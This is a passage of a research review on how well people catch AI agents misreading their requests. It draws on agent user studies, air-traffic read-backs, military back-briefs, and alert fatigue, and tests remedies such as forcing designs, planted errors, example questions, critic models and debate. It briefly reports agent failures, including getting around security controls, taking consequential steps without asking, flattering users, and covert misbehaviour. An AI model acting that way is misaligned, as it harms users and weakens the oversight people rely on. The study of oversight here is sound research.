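The developers reported how much effort review took, but nobody measured how many faults they missed. A colleague's code is hard to read too, so the difficulty may come more from not having written the code than from AI in particular. If Bainbridge is right, the difficulty will grow as developers write less code themselves, but interviewing people once can't show whether it does.

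The difficulty of reading code matters for misread intent because code is often more specific than the plan, as the delete command was in the branch example. A developer who finds code tiring and reads the plan instead can therefore miss a misreading that is visible only in the code.

### Drafting a plan with the agent

Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues plan in a way that could reveal an agent's misunderstanding before work starts. They ask the agent to justify its choices or tell it which of several approaches to take. One writes the crucial code himself when the agent keeps misunderstanding what he wants.

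*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes more of these habits. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026. They chose the threads with the most descriptions of supervision, so people with elaborate routines are probably over-represented.

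In these threads, one developer gives the agent a draft plan and asks it to look for anything missing. Another uses a saved set of instructions called "grill-me", which makes the agent interview them about the task. Others write down which files the agent may change and what it must leave alone. Some use two models, and either have each write a plan and then combine the best parts, or have one write the plan while the other criticises it.

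A principal who reviews a finished plan has to spot any problems in it, and if they find none, the work goes ahead. If the agent instead drafts the plan by interviewing the principal, it might ask, "Only the branches on your computer, or the ones on the shared server too?" The principal then has to make a decision, but doesn't need to have thought of the remote branches beforehand. Writing "don't touch the shared server" into the plan would work just as well, but only if the principal thought of the server.

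Drafting together can easily turn back into approving, though. The developers in Park's study revised the plan until they were satisfied, but if the agent writes each new version, the developer still ends by approving a polished text as usual. The agent also chooses the questions, and it is unlikely to ask about a word it treats as clear. The developer who uses "grill-me" keeps answering until the agent reaches "full understanding", so the agent judges its own understanding.

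Using two agents helps most when they disagree. If one plan deletes local branches and the other deletes remote ones, the principal can see that the request is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because neither agent knows what the principal meant. One developer in the Microsoft interviews gives two agents the same prompt and has more confidence in the answer if they match. That is sensible for a factual report but not for working out what the principal meant. Another developer, in Park's Reddit threads, has two agents criticise and revise a plan until they agree, which could remove a useful disagreement before anyone sees it.

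Park and colleagues didn't measure whether plans drafted this way contain fewer misreadings. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could edit plans often made sound ones worse. One of the developers said that a plan can't capture everything he intends, because the agent compresses some things and guesses others, and that he finds the gaps only when he reviews the result. Another said that most of his corrections concern something he forgot to tell the agent.

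A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave an example of such a gap. He might describe a journey from X to Y with a break at T, and the agent would write a program that stops at T. He wanted a program that lets the user set how long the stop lasts. A plan that said "stop at T" would have matched his description but left out that setting.

### Wrong assumptions about new users

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studied 31 people who often used chatbots but had never used an agent. In one-hour video sessions, participants thought aloud while using one of two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator or Manus, for two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants chose their own destinations and topics, so the agents were working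 to their own preferences.

The agents sometimes made wrong assumptions about participants. One participant asked for slides about bats and got photographs with very little text. They complained that the agent had taken them for an expert, when they knew too little to give a talk from pictures alone. Another received basic travel tips suited to someone who had never flown or never visited the country. A third distrusted the agent because it hadn't asked whether they wanted one bed or two.

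The first two participants noticed the wrong assumption in what the agent produced. A plan to "make slides with photographs of bats" probably wouldn't have warned the speaker that the slides would have hardly any text. Another participant said such gaps arise because "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Shome and colleagues don't report how often the agents made wrong assumptions or how often participants missed them.

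Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking Operator because it suspected a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message when this happened, and many users didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed their own security settings or thought they had made a mistake.

The researchers knew about these unnoticed errors because they were watching the screen. They couldn't have spotted a misread intent that way. For example, a slide deck of bat photographs looks fine to an observer who doesn't know what the speaker needs.

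### Failures people say they would notice

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. They had sorted the failures from Reddit into 23 kinds, and each participant read descriptions of five kinds, with an example of each. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind.

People tended to rate the kinds of agent behavior they considered more serious as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Examples include getting around security controls and taking consequential steps without asking.

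People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may teach users what to look for, but the gap could also appear without any learning, because people who missed a failure will say it never happened to them. The same problem affects the finding that people had more often experienced the kinds of failure they rated as easy to notice.

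These ratings are also predictions, made by people who had just read what the agent did wrong. In the photograph experiment, most participants who missed every swap believed they would have noticed one. The category closest to misread intent also includes plans that are merely too complicated, so even an accurate rating for it wouldn't show how noticeable misreadings are.

People also forget failures they noticed. Before showing any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant sort, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned agents that respond to criticism with flattery or needless apologies, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about this said they had experienced it. Open-ended interviews like those at Microsoft probably miss many failures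 for the same reason, so a low number of unprompted mentions of misread plans would be poor evidence that misread plans are rare.

Public incident records don't depend on the user's memory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents. In one, Lovable's coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the faulty check reached more than 170 apps unnoticed. An outsider can find a fault like that because everybody agrees on what an access check is for. In another, a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. The charge to his card made the mistake obvious. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts cover reported cases and don't measure how often failures occur.

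A misreading that leaves no such trace may appear in neither surveys nor incident records. To find it, a researcher would have to go through finished work with the principal and ask what they had meant at each point the request left open. Even then, the answers might be unreliable, since many of the people who sent the wrong cancellation letter said afterwards that it was what they wanted.

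## Records of read-backs, warnings and alerts in other fields

Air traffic control radio is recorded, so researchers can count mistakes that interviews would miss because nobody noticed them at the time. When a controller gives a pilot an instruction, such as a new altitude, the pilot repeats it in what is called a read-back, and the controller is supposed to listen for errors. If the pilot repeats the instruction wrongly, that is a read-back error, and if the controller then fails to correct it, that is a hear-back error. Checking a read-back is a lot like checking a restatement, because in both cases the person who gave the instruction checks someone else's account of it.

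### How often controllers catch a wrong read-back

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) uses 47 hours of tape from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) uses tape from the towers that control runways. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers the controllers who handle arrivals and departures around large airports.

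| Controllers | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Left uncorrected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports | 3,576 | 27 | 3 | 89% |
| Tower | 8,444 | 19 | 7 | 63% |
| Arrivals and departures | 9,409 | 81 | 32 | 60% |

A controller who noticed a harmless slip but let it pass counts here as having missed it, so the true detection rates may be somewhat higher.

The arrivals and departures controllers heard about 170 read-backs an hour, and about one in a hundred was wrong. They still corrected 60% of the errors, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. So a steady stream of requests with few faults doesn't have to lead to rubber-stamping. But controllers are trained for this, each read-back lasts a few seconds, and they can be heavily penalized for a miss. One controller complained of losing certification for missing one read-back out of probably a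 hundred in a rush.

The detection rate also depended on what the pilot got wrong. The same controllers corrected 11 of 14 wrong altitudes but only 13 of 29 wrong headings (compass directions). Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers assign the same altitudes routinely, which may make a wrong one stand out. The numbers are small, but if the explanation is right, a principal should spot a misreading of a weekly request more easily than a misreading of a new one.

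Someone who corrects one mistake can still miss another. In one exchange on Cardosi's tapes, a pilot read back both a speed and an altimeter setting incorrectly. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, but missed that the pilot had said 300 knots instead of 200. A principal who sends the branch plan back because of its 90-day limit could similarly overlook the remote branches.

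Pilots made more read-back errors when instructions were long. During flight between airports, instructions with five or more pieces of information were 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. Cardosi attributes this to the load on the pilot's memory, so it probably doesn't apply to agents, which can usually reread the request.

### Hearing what one expects

Cardosi's main explanation for the misses is expectation. More than 99% of read-backs are correct, so controllers may hear a correct one even when the pilot has said something else. She acknowledges that the tapes can't be used to test this, because they don't show what else the controller was doing or thinking about.

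Some support comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers voluntarily report things that went wrong. *Human Factors in Aviation Operations* (Monan, 1988) analysed 417 incidents from 1981 to 1983 involving misheard or mishandled numbers. Pilots, some with more than 20,000 hours of flying experience, repeatedly wrote that they had heard what they expected or wanted to hear. Controllers often didn't know they had missed a wrong read-back until someone replayed the tape.

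Pilots also took silence as confirmation. One crew thought it was too early for a descent to 6,000 feet, but went ahead because the controller hadn't contradicted their read-back. The read-back didn't express their doubt, so the controller had no reason to listen more carefully. An agent does the same if it is unsure which branches the principal means but writes only "branches" in its plan. In *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) advise pilots to ask when they are unsure, and never to read back a guess in the hope that the controller will catch it.

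In 71 of Monan's incidents, the crew heard and repeated the instruction correctly but then did not follow it. In 46 of these, the crew had misused the device that reminds pilots of their assigned altitude. A pilot or an AI agent can restate an instruction accurately and still fail to carry it out.

These incidents can't provide a detection rate, because a wrong read-back that the controller corrects rarely leads to a report.

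### Correct read-backs of the wrong instruction

Sometimes a controller gives the wrong instruction and the pilot repeats it correctly. In 386 later incident reports, Cardosi and colleagues found 73 cases where the controller failed to notice the error, including a few where the pilot announced a plan that should have sounded wrong. One controller meant to assign a heading of 050 degrees, said 200, and didn't catch the mistake when the pilot repeated 200.

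The controllers knew what they meant, heard something different, and didn't object. This illustrates the risk of illusory transparency when an agent repeats the principal's own words.

Another case in the same reports is very similar to the branch plan. A controller told a pilot to turn left to heading 270, and the pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought the pilot was turning from heading 310 to heading 270, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and the aircraft came too close to another. The reply fitted both readings because it didn't say whether the numbers were headings or altitudes.

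Cardosi and colleagues recommend that pilots say what each number refers to, as in "climbing to 230". In the branch plan, the word "remote" would serve the same purpose. But people in aviation had to learn from incidents which words a read-back needs. An agent receives requests on any subject, so no short list of required words could cover them all.

### How well subordinates understand a commander's intent

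Subordinates give a back-brief in their own words, partly to show that they understand the order's purpose and could adapt if the situation changed. No published study appears to have measured how many misunderstandings back-briefs catch by comparing units with and without them. There is some evidence on how often misunderstandings occur.

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied four army battalions, each with four company commanders who had received their battalion commander's orders. Each company commander read two reports on how a simulated operation was developing and said how they would respond. The battalion commanders then compared these 32 responses with their own.

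The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the company commanders' 32 decisions (53%) matched their intent. In three of the 17, the match was a coincidence, because the company commander had misinterpreted the reports. In another three, the battalion commander accepted a decision that was substantially different from his own. That leaves 11 decisions (34%) that matched for the right reasons.

The decisions differed in 18 cases, and the battalion commanders recognised the difference in 15, a rough detection rate of 83%. This is encouraging for people who check an account of their own wishes, but the commanders had their own responses to compare with, and few principals write a plan before reading the agent's. In the three cases they accepted, the commanders may have thought the different decision was just as good.

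The three coincidences are harder to deal with, because comparing decisions can't reveal a misunderstanding that happens to produce the right decision. An agent could likewise propose deleting only local branches because it found no remote ones that day, then delete remote ones the next time it receives the same request.

A back-brief before the operation might not have exposed all these differences either, because they appeared when the company commanders had to respond to new events. Similarly, a principal who approves an agent's restatement might not learn how the agent would handle a case that neither of them mentioned.

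### Browser warnings and app permissions

*Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed when a page looked dangerous. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's.

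People often heed warnings, and the difference between the browsers suggests that design matters. Firefox by default remembered when a user had accepted a site's faulty security certificate, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings, but the warnings and the users also differed in other ways. Like an approval rate, the share of warnings that people ignore doesn't show whether they decided correctly. Many sites with faulty certificates are harmless, so continuing may be the right decision.

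A browser shows a warning only when it detects something suspicious, while an agent may ask for approval whether or not anything is wrong. Android's old permission screens were more like an agent's requests, because they appeared each time someone installed an app and listed what it would be able to do, such as read contacts. Felt and colleagues reported in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation. In their online survey of 308 people, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

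Many of those users would have gained little by reading more carefully, because they didn't understand the terms. The same is true of a novice who sees a Git command in a permission prompt, but less true of a principal who reads a plain-language restatement.

Repetition also weakens people's response to a warning, an effect psychologists call habituation. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling with further repetition. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed. In a later five-day study, the same group found that attention partly recovered overnight.

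A weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone has stopped noticing danger, since a familiar picture takes less effort to recognise. But in the group's three-week field experiment, people also heeded app permission warnings less over time. This supports the idea that repetition contributed to the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers.

Habituation is a less obvious explanation for why reviewers miss misreadings in plans. The approve button and numbered list look the same every time, but the text is new. People may get used to the screen and read the text less carefully, or the new text may keep their attention. The scanning experiments don't show which happens, because they repeated warnings with the same content.

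### Alerts in hospitals

Medical software warns clinicians when, for example, a new prescription could interact with a drug the patient already takes. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding an alert is often good judgment, because the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. So override rates are no better than approval rates as a measure of how well people review.

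*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. One was overload, from too much work, complicated work or too many uninformative alerts. The other was desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. The study used records of drug alerts and reminders about recommended care for 112 primary care clinicians from 2010 to mid-2013.

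Clinicians with more patients and visits were no less likely to accept alerts. However, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Responses to newly introduced reminders did not show the steady decline over time that would be expected from desensitisation.

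For these clinicians, the number of reminders in a visit and how often they were repeated seemed to matter more than how busy the clinicians were. But the reminders were not assigned at random. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and their doctors may have good reasons to deal with something else first.

If the pattern holds for agents, five questions about one task would get less careful answers than one question about each of five tasks. Repeating a question the principal has already settled would be especially harmful. But Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they were right to, so their results can't show how many useful alerts people missed.

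A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, credits Ancker and colleagues with a model in which many alerts push clinicians from analysis to quick rules of thumb. Their study used records of clinicians' actions, which can't show how the clinicians were thinking. The review also cites a study in UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The review cautions that this study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts and can't establish the cause.

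Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, a clinician said they open a patient's chart with a specific goal, so they dismiss alerts about something else. A plan has an advantage here because it concerns the task the principal has just requested. Another comment in the study was that the alerts caused no fatigue because they were so ineffective that nobody relied on them. People who have stopped reading may not feel tired, so asking reviewers whether they are fatigued could miss the worst cases.

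### Comparing these tasks with reviewing a plan

| What the person checks | Length | Wording | How often something is wrong | When a mistake shows | Did the person write the original instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | A few words | Mostly fixed | About 1% | Often within minutes | Yes |
| Back-brief | A short talk | Free | Unknown | During the operation | Yes |
| Browser warning | A few lines | Fixed | Unknown, with many false alarms | Often never | No |
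| Clinical alert | A few lines | Mostly fixed | Unknown, with many false alarms | Days later or never | Often, if it concerns their own order |
| Agent's plan | A few lines to several pages | Free | Unknown | Minutes to weeks later, or never | Usually |

The results on warnings and alerts apply best to permission prompts, which are also short, repetitive and mainly about danger. They are weak evidence of whether people notice when an AI has misunderstood their request, because someone deciding whether to trust a website isn't comparing the warning with anything they asked for.

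Read-backs are closer to restatements, but a controller can compare "heading 200" with "heading 050" word for word. Controllers also have a written note of each flight's instructions, and Cardosi and colleagues advise them to check the read-back against it. A paraphrase may change nearly every word of the request without being wrong, so the principal has to decide whether each change of wording also changes the meaning. That is probably harder, although the principal can take as long as they like to read text on a screen, while a controller hears a read-back once.

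Pilots mostly get instructions wrong by mishearing or forgetting them, and a read-back exposes both errors. An agent can repeat "clean up old branches" word for word and still misunderstand it, so its repetition would be easy to check but pointless. Only a restatement in different, more specific words could reveal the misunderstanding.

Controllers also get a second chance to catch an error when they see on radar that an aircraft is turning the wrong way. Monan thought some of them relied on radar instead of listening. In several incidents, the controller noticed the mistake only after the aircraft had passed the traffic it was supposed to avoid. Like interrupting an agent, the radar check helps only while someone can still prevent or undo the damage.

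## Trials of ways to make reviewers catch more errors

A remedy has to address the reason the reviewer missed the error. Slowing reviewers down may help those who approve plans without reading them, but it won't supply a word missing from the plan or teach anyone what a Git command does. Researchers have tested remedies for each of these problems, though more often with meal photographs, mazes and short programs than with agents' plans.

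### Making people think before they approve

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested simpler kinds of cognitive forcing than the questions about plans described earlier. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste as explanations. It identified the right ingredient to remove in three quarters of the meals.

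In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people chose without any AI. The table covers the meals where the AI was wrong.

| Design | Picked the right ingredient to remove | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
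|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The three forcing designs helped, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them. None of the designs worked reliably better than the others, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer making people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

Across all the meals, average accuracy was almost the same with the forcing designs (57%) as with the ordinary ones (56%). Since forcing raised accuracy so much when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. People apparently rejected more of the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad.

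The AI's errors were omissions, in which it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. That makes the result more relevant to the branch plan than most. However, participants could see the whole meal, whereas someone who pauses for 30 seconds over the branch plan has no picture of the shared server.

The evidence that the forcing designs made users less satisfied is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People rated these designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but not as more difficult to work with. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The claim of a trade-off is based mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when its AI was wrong. That could happen simply because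 people who trust a system follow it more often.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, the part of the task closest to noticing an error (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

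Two analyses of the later test by Ghosh and colleagues gave conflicting results about the benefit of asking reviewers questions about a plan. The test does suggest that such questions needn't be a burden, since overall workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than those about assumptions, but the "what if" group missed the most faults in the main analysis. If that analysis is right, a company that relied on user ratings to choose its review questions would choose the wrong ones.

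An agent could apply deciding first to plans by asking the principal, before showing its own restatement, to list what should be gone afterwards and what must still be there. The principal would then have something to compare the plan with, as the battalion commanders did. This would expose any contradiction between the plan and the lists, but a principal who has never thought of remote branches would leave them off both lists.

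### Fewer requests and planted errors

If reviewers tire, agents could ask for their review less often. The only evidence that this raises detection is Turan's simulation and the experiment on covert misbehaviour described earlier. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users of a coding agent to receive more or fewer prompts and then counted the faults they caught.

Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. A reviewer who sees a list of 40 deleted branches might notice that the agent was working in the wrong place, which is hard to see from one command. But the agent would have to show a batch of deletions on a shared server before making them, because a review afterwards comes too late.

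They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer is still paying attention. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break or retraining. Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers used a planted command to measure detection, but it didn't test whether people improve when they know that errors may be planted or learn that they missed one.

Research on visual search suggests that planting errors in plans might help reviewers catch real ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people miss many more targets when targets appear in 1% or 2% of images than when they appear in half. Brief retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep catching rare targets afterwards. However, rarity had made people less willing to report a target without changing how well they could tell targets from other objects. Planted errors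 might therefore make reviewers reject sound plans more often, as well as faulty ones.

Planting a misreading is also harder than planting a dangerous command, because the software needs information about what the principal meant. If the principal has specified local branches, the software could change "local" to "remote" in the plan. But it couldn't plant an error on a point that nobody has settled, which is where the branch plan fails.

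### When explanations help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people recognise when an AI is wrong. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

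Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

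These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answers made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answers more often in both cases. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think participants learned to rely on the AI less there because its mistakes were easy to see.

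An agent's reasons for its plan could have the same effect. "Removing merged branches makes the list easier to read" is true whether the branches are local or remote, so it makes the plan more convincing without making it easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation therefore helps only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, one of them correct. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

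The highlighted path made no reliable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") worked no better than the bare answer, probably because people had to trace every step themselves. A prose plan is much like those directions, because the reader has to work out where each step leads.

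Raising the payment for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the large mazes. So some people who accept wrong answers could catch them but don't find it worth the effort.

In a small exploratory test, a program turned the highlighted path blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. But the program needed the location of the error to change the colour, and an agent that has misread a request doesn't have that information.

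Software can still highlight facts about an action without knowing whether the principal wants it. For example, it could show every command that changes the shared server in a different colour. Git can also report what a deletion would do on the server without carrying it out. Someone who meant to delete only local branches would then just have to notice a colour or an unexpected list, which is much more like seeing a line cross a wall than like reading "delete the selected branches".

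### Confirming examples

An example often has to specify details that a general description leaves open. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) relies on this in its tool TiCoder, by having a programmer confirm examples of what a program should do. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues developed the method further and tested it with people.

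In one TiCoder example, a programmer asks for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The model writes several candidate programs without showing them. Some accept `aa_bb_cc` and some don't, and both behaviours fit the request. TiCoder asks the programmer whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. If the programmer says no, it discards the candidates that accept it, then asks about another example.

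TiCoder chooses questions that divide the candidates as evenly as possible. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

score = min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

An even split scores 1, and either answer then removes half the candidates. A test on which all the candidates agree scores 0.

In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge the AI's code correctly and reported less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues also tested the method on two standard sets of programming problems with four language models. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the tool's top suggestion was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. A program answered these questions by consulting the correct solution, so the result doesn't account for human reviewers who might misunderstand an example or lose patience.

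The same method could be applied to the branch request. In this invented example, the agent drafts four readings of "clean up old branches":

- A: delete merged branches on the user's computer.
- B: delete all branches on the user's computer that are unchanged for 90 days, merged or not.
- C: delete merged branches on the shared server.
- D: delete merged branches in both places.

It then looks for real branches that the readings treat differently. All the branches below have been unchanged for a year.

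| Branch | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old-login, merged, on the user's computer | Delete | Delete | Keep | Delete | 0.33 |
| old-login, merged, on the shared server | Keep | Keep | Delete | Delete | 1 |
| new-search, unmerged, on the user's computer | Keep | Delete | Keep | Keep | 0.33 |

The agent first asks, "Should I delete or keep old-login on the shared server?" If the answer is "keep", only A and B remain, and the agent asks about new-search to choose between them. If the answer is "delete", it asks about the local copy of old-login to choose between C and D. Either way, the agent needs only two questions to identify which of the four readings is correct. The principal needs to know what the shared server is, but doesn't need to have thought of it beforehand or notice that a word is missing.

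The method fails if the agent doesn't consider the right reading. Suppose it considers only C and D. Both delete the server copy of old-login, so the question about that copy scores 0 and the agent never asks it. Developers could add a rule that the agent must show one real item from anything it can't restore, whatever the score. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this method on agents' plans.

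An agent can also state its assumption, as in "I take 'branches' to mean those on the shared server." This gives the principal a sentence to reject, but again only if the agent recognises that it has made an assumption. In their experiment, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o review each step of a finished plan and state the assumptions behind it. A second pass like this might reveal assumptions that the plan left unstated.

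Another option is to show rival interpretations side by side. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting words that suggested a review was positive in one colour and words that suggested it was negative in another. In a pilot study, this seemed to mislead people less than explaining only the AI's answer, but the main experiment found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Showing rival interpretations might work better for a request, because the principal usually knows which one is right without having to weigh the evidence.

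### Showing choices instead of writing instructions

People can also give an AI examples in place of part of the request. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later made their own choices from 13 similar pairs, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict from either the earlier choices or the written instructions.

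It was right 74% of the time with the choices and 71% with the instructions, while guessing would have scored 50%. The three-point gap is small, less than half a choice in 13. More strikingly, it predicted as well from only two earlier choices as it did from the instructions.

When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people struggle to do it. People's own instructions fell furthest short when their choices often departed from the standard economic theory of rational choice, perhaps because such preferences are hard to express as rules.

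Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When participants decided which one to give the AI, they picked the better one no more often than chance would predict. A setting that lets users choose between describing and demonstrating what they want may therefore help less than it appears to.

Ellis and Huang studied how people convey preferences before an AI acts, not whether they catch its mistakes. Their lotteries also came from a narrow family, so earlier choices predicted later ones well. A principal who has deleted local branches ten times may want the server cleared the next time. Past choices would then suggest the wrong interpretation, but questions about the current branches would still reveal the right one.

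### Critics and debate

Confirming an example mostly requires principals to know what they want, but judging a plan's steps can require skills they lack. Researchers at OpenAI have tested Leike's idea that a second model could point out faults. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues reported that people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when a model suggested criticisms.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports. The people therefore helped by filtering out false reports, though a reviewer who believes one can still reject sound work.

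In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023 with human debaters. The judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters could read and quote it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

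An agent that proposes and defends a plan is in the position of the single adviser. Adding an opponent might help, depending on the form of the debate. In a 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people who read one written argument for each of two answers, with neither side able to reply, did no better than people who read no arguments.

In these debates, the debaters could quote from texts that contained the answer. For the branch plan, debaters could similarly quote server records to settle whether a colleague still uses a branch. But no document records whether the principal meant local or remote branches, so debaters can at most make sure that the principal considers both.

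### Proposals from researchers and governments

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen measures to help people oversee agents, recommend combining several of them, and call for evaluations. The table shows how far others have tested some of the main ones.

| Proposal | Closest evidence | Tested on AI plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own decision before seeing the AI's | Fewer people followed wrong suggestions about meals | No known trial |
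| Answer questions about assumptions | Contradictory results in one experiment | Yes |
| Approve only some actions | A simulation and one experiment on covert misbehaviour | No known trial |
| Review work in batches | None found | No known trial |
| Plant known errors | Retraining helped in visual search | No known trial |
| Monitor reviewers for signs of fatigue | Falling refusals in Anthropic's test, with other possible causes | No known trial |

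Some of the organisational proposals could make misread intent harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest sharing oversight of long tasks between several people, so that nobody has to review while tired, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the output is approved. Both proposals make sense for dangerous commands, which a rested and impartial colleague can recognise. But the principal, who usually benefits from approval, is also the only person who knows what the request meant. An organisation could have a colleague check the steps while the principal confirms the restatement.

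Review times are as ambiguous as approval rates, since shorter reviews could mean that the plans have become clearer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data could become a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people are judged by it.

Governments and developers have mostly proposed rules for when an agent must stop for human approval. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents asks organisations to set approval checkpoints for four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. A related proposal, graduated autonomy, relaxes the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If the organisation measures reliability by counting approvals, the agent will gain autonomy even when its reviewer approves plans without reading them.

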